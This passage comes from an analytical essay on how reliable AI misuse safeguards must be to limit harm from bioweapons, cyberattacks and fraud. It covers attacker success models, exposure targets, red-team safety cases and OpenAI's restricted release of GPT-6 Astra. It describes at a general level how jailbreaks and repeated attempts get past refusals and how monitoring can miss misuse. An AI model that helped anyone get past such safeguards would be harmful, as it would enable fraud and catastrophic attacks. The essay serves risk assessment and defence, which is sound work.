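| 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a very large event | Almost nothing | 99% |

The two safeguards have to be about equally good under either dollar limit. Only the event limit requires the safeguard against epidemics to be much better than the other.

### When attempts are not independent

The people who get past a safeguard are probably more capable than those it stops, but the formula gives every attempt the same chance of success. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 attackers are skilled and would succeed half the time, while the other 990 would succeed 0.5% of the time. The average is still about 1%. A safeguard that stops every unskilled attacker and half the skilled ones blocks 99.5% of attempts. The formula then predicts 0.05 successes, but the five skilled attackers who get through would succeed 2.5 times on average, with a 97% chance of at least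 one success.

Safeguards can also fail for everyone at once. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to give help it should refuse, and some jailbreaks work for many kinds of request. If a safeguard normally blocks 99% of attempts but has a 10% chance each year of failing completely, the expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.1 to 1.09, and the chance of at least one rises from 9.5% to 19%. The expected number of frauds also rises elevenfold. Testing the safeguard in an ordinary week would show that it blocks 99% of attempts, but would miss most of the risk.

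A safeguard must also withstand repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past it, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, one of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a model credit only if it avoids unsafe help in every attack in a series.

OpenAI, however, thinks that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it is less concerned about a single harmful answer that gets past one layer of defence. It relies on refusals, blocks and account bans to create "meaningful friction" for the general public. It therefore does not claim that its safeguards are perfect, although catastrophic harm supposedly requires perfect safeguards.

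### Exposure targets for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues express the requirement for cyber safeguards as a share of the exposure that a public interface would create. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would need an effective exposure of about 1.5% to keep the harm that AI adds below $1 billion a year, and about 0.74% to keep it below $500 million.

These percentages are the target divided by the $67.9 billion estimate, so they are only as reliable as that estimate. For the $1 billion target, the allowed exposure rises to 7.4% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, and falls to 0.74% if cybercrime costs $1 trillion. If existing criminals also used the model, which the estimate leaves out, the allowed exposure would fall to about 0.6%.

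Anterola and colleagues conclude that ordinary public access is too risky for the most capable models, even with strong safeguards. Only use inside the company clearly meets the $1 billion target. Access for vetted customers meets it on their central assumptions, but might not if the true cost of cybercrime is near the top of the range. They call the percentages audit targets and offer no evidence that any existing arrangement achieves them.

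To check a company's claim, an auditor would need to know how often its identity checks accept a false identity, how often harmful use escapes its monitoring, and how often people get around refusals. The auditor would also need figures on stolen accounts, on customers who pass their access to others, and on how well the company protects the model's weights. Five such routes that each let through 0.3% of public exposure would together use up the whole 1.5%.

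Auditors can measure some of these rates. If about 200 realistic attempts to pass an identity check all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that the check lets through less than 1.5% of such attempts. About 400 failed attempts would lower that limit to 0.74%. But the attempts have to resemble those of real criminals, who adapt. Anterola and colleagues say that the data they need are scattered and may not all be public, and that no institution yet has the power to compel such audits against a standard shared by all companies. SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

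### Turning test results into expected harm

Another approach is to measure how much a safeguard slows an attacker down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a hypothetical developer might argue that, with safeguards in place, its AI assistant adds less than some threshold T of expected harm. T can be measured in deaths or dollars a year, so in principle the method suits either kind of harm.

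The developer first writes a set of harmful requests that represent one route to harm. It then pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards, and records how many requests each member gets the assistant to fulfil and how long that takes. Account bans are hard to test at the same time, so a separate team measures how much delay a ban causes, and the developer adds that to the first team's results.

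A second model converts the delay into harm. The yearly harm in a given situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Safeguards don't change a, D or f(t). They delay p(t), so that an attacker reaches the same chance of success later, and some give up first. The harm that the assistant adds is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

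For example, suppose that an assistant without safeguards gives novices a 10% chance of success after three months of work, that they have no chance without the assistant, and that safeguards add another three months. Righetti estimates that half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so the safeguards would halve both the number who last the six months and the expected harm. By the same rule, cutting the harm by 99% would require safeguards that make the work take 25 years. The rule can't hold over such a long period, but it suggests that a delay of a few months protects much less than it sounds.

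The red team's results replace only one of the uncertain inputs. Experts still have to estimate the number of attempts and the damage, with as little evidence as in Righetti's model. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest erring on the side of caution, but warn that too much caution would amount to "crying wolf".

### How quickly a developer must respond

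Clymer and colleagues also plan for safeguards failing after release. The developer keeps testing the safeguards while the public uses the assistant. If the estimated harm is heading towards T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example numbers, the safeguards fail completely on one day, and the expected harm passes T three months later. A month is fast enough because the attackers in the model need at least two weeks, and usually much longer, to do large-scale harm.

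The simulation assumes a failure attracts no additional attackers, which seems optimistic if the news spreads. The method is limited to novices with less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues say the argument is hard to make where a few requests or a few days are enough to do serious harm. It is harder still where there are so many ways to cause harm that no set of test requests could represent them.

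Much of fraud falls under those exceptions. A criminal can use a model to write a convincing message within minutes. If safeguards against cybercrime failed completely for a month, and criminals took full advantage at once, the added harm would be a twelfth of $67.9 billion, or about $5.7 billion. At that rate, the harm would use up a yearly allowance of $1 billion in about five days. The real pace would be slower because criminals would need time to notice the failure and expand. Even so, a month's delay that is tolerable for a slow biological attack could be too long for fraud, although each loss is small.

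### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it initially limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to follow within days.

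Access to the sensitive functions depends on both the user and the request. Approved defenders can join a programme called Daybreak Blue. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists the controls as identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. In OpenAI's tests on requests to demonstrate that a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. It fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, even under Daybreak Blue.

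The 2.4% is the share of test requests that the model completes, so it isn't directly comparable to Anterola and colleagues' 1.5% target for effective exposure, which depends on how much harm gets through, including harm from stolen accounts. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests in a set designed to get past refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That test leaves out the other layers of protection, so it can't show whether the whole system meets the target either.

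OpenAI planned for three cyber catastrophes: a worm that exploits widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. Restricted release suits these scenarios because it reduces the number of people with the dangerous ability from millions to thousands, but it doesn't remove the risk. If Daybreak had 5,000 accounts and criminals took over 1 in 1,000 each year, they would gain five accounts, and one might be enough to create a worm.

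Restricting cyber functions does much less to prevent fraud. If Astra's restrictions stopped every kind of attack in Anterola and colleagues' model except phishing and business email fraud, effective exposure would still be about 50%, more than 30 times the target. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse requests to commit fraud, and reports that it handles them more safely than its predecessor. But a request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice is real.

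The restrictions also hinder defenders. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work and to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wants. In November it released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, some of the exposure that a restricted release prevents moves to other models.

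Giving vetted defenders wider access makes up for some of the defensive work that restrictions prevent. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the EU's cyber agency used the company's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. These are OpenAI's own examples, and they don't show how many flaws defenders would have found with fewer restrictions.

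### What a quiet record shows

A company can learn from small failures if they happen often enough. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that if a developer can withdraw a model, someone will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse occurs. Its author therefore considers biological and cyber misuse of such models relatively low-stakes. But in a footnote, the author doubts that a good record with past models is much evidence that a sophisticated team won't repeatedly get past a new model's safeguards. The author suggests that such a record might be enough if the concern is a hundred teams and a few successes are acceptable.

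Small attacks give the most useful warning of large ones when both use the same abilities. Thousands of ordinary break-ins would show that criminals were getting past a model's cyber safeguards, possibly in time to prevent a worm. But an attempt to start an epidemic may produce no visible harm until it succeeds.

GovAI's two headline estimates of the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic are 0.1% and 0.6%. The chance of going 20 years without one is 98% under the lower estimate and 89% under the higher. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would, after 20 such years, give the lower one a 52.5% chance. It would take about 600 years without an epidemic to make the lower estimate 20 times as likely as the higher one. A single epidemic in the first year would be far more informative, raising the chance of the higher estimate from 50% to 86%, but it would kill perhaps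 2 million people.

With 1 million attempts at fraud, as in the first table, about 19 frauds succeed each week if a safeguard blocks 90% of attempts, and about two succeed if it blocks 99%. A week of complete data would be enough to tell the two safeguards apart, but a company sees only the misuse it detects. A month with few detected cases could therefore mean that the safeguards are working or that the monitoring is failing.

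For epidemics, a company could track the steps that come before one. From its records, it might learn how many people persistently ask for dangerous biological help, how many of them get any, and how long it takes to stop them. OpenAI already sends accounts that pass certain risk levels for closer review. These measures could change noticeably within a year even if no epidemic occurs, but they would miss anyone who had moved to an open-weight model.
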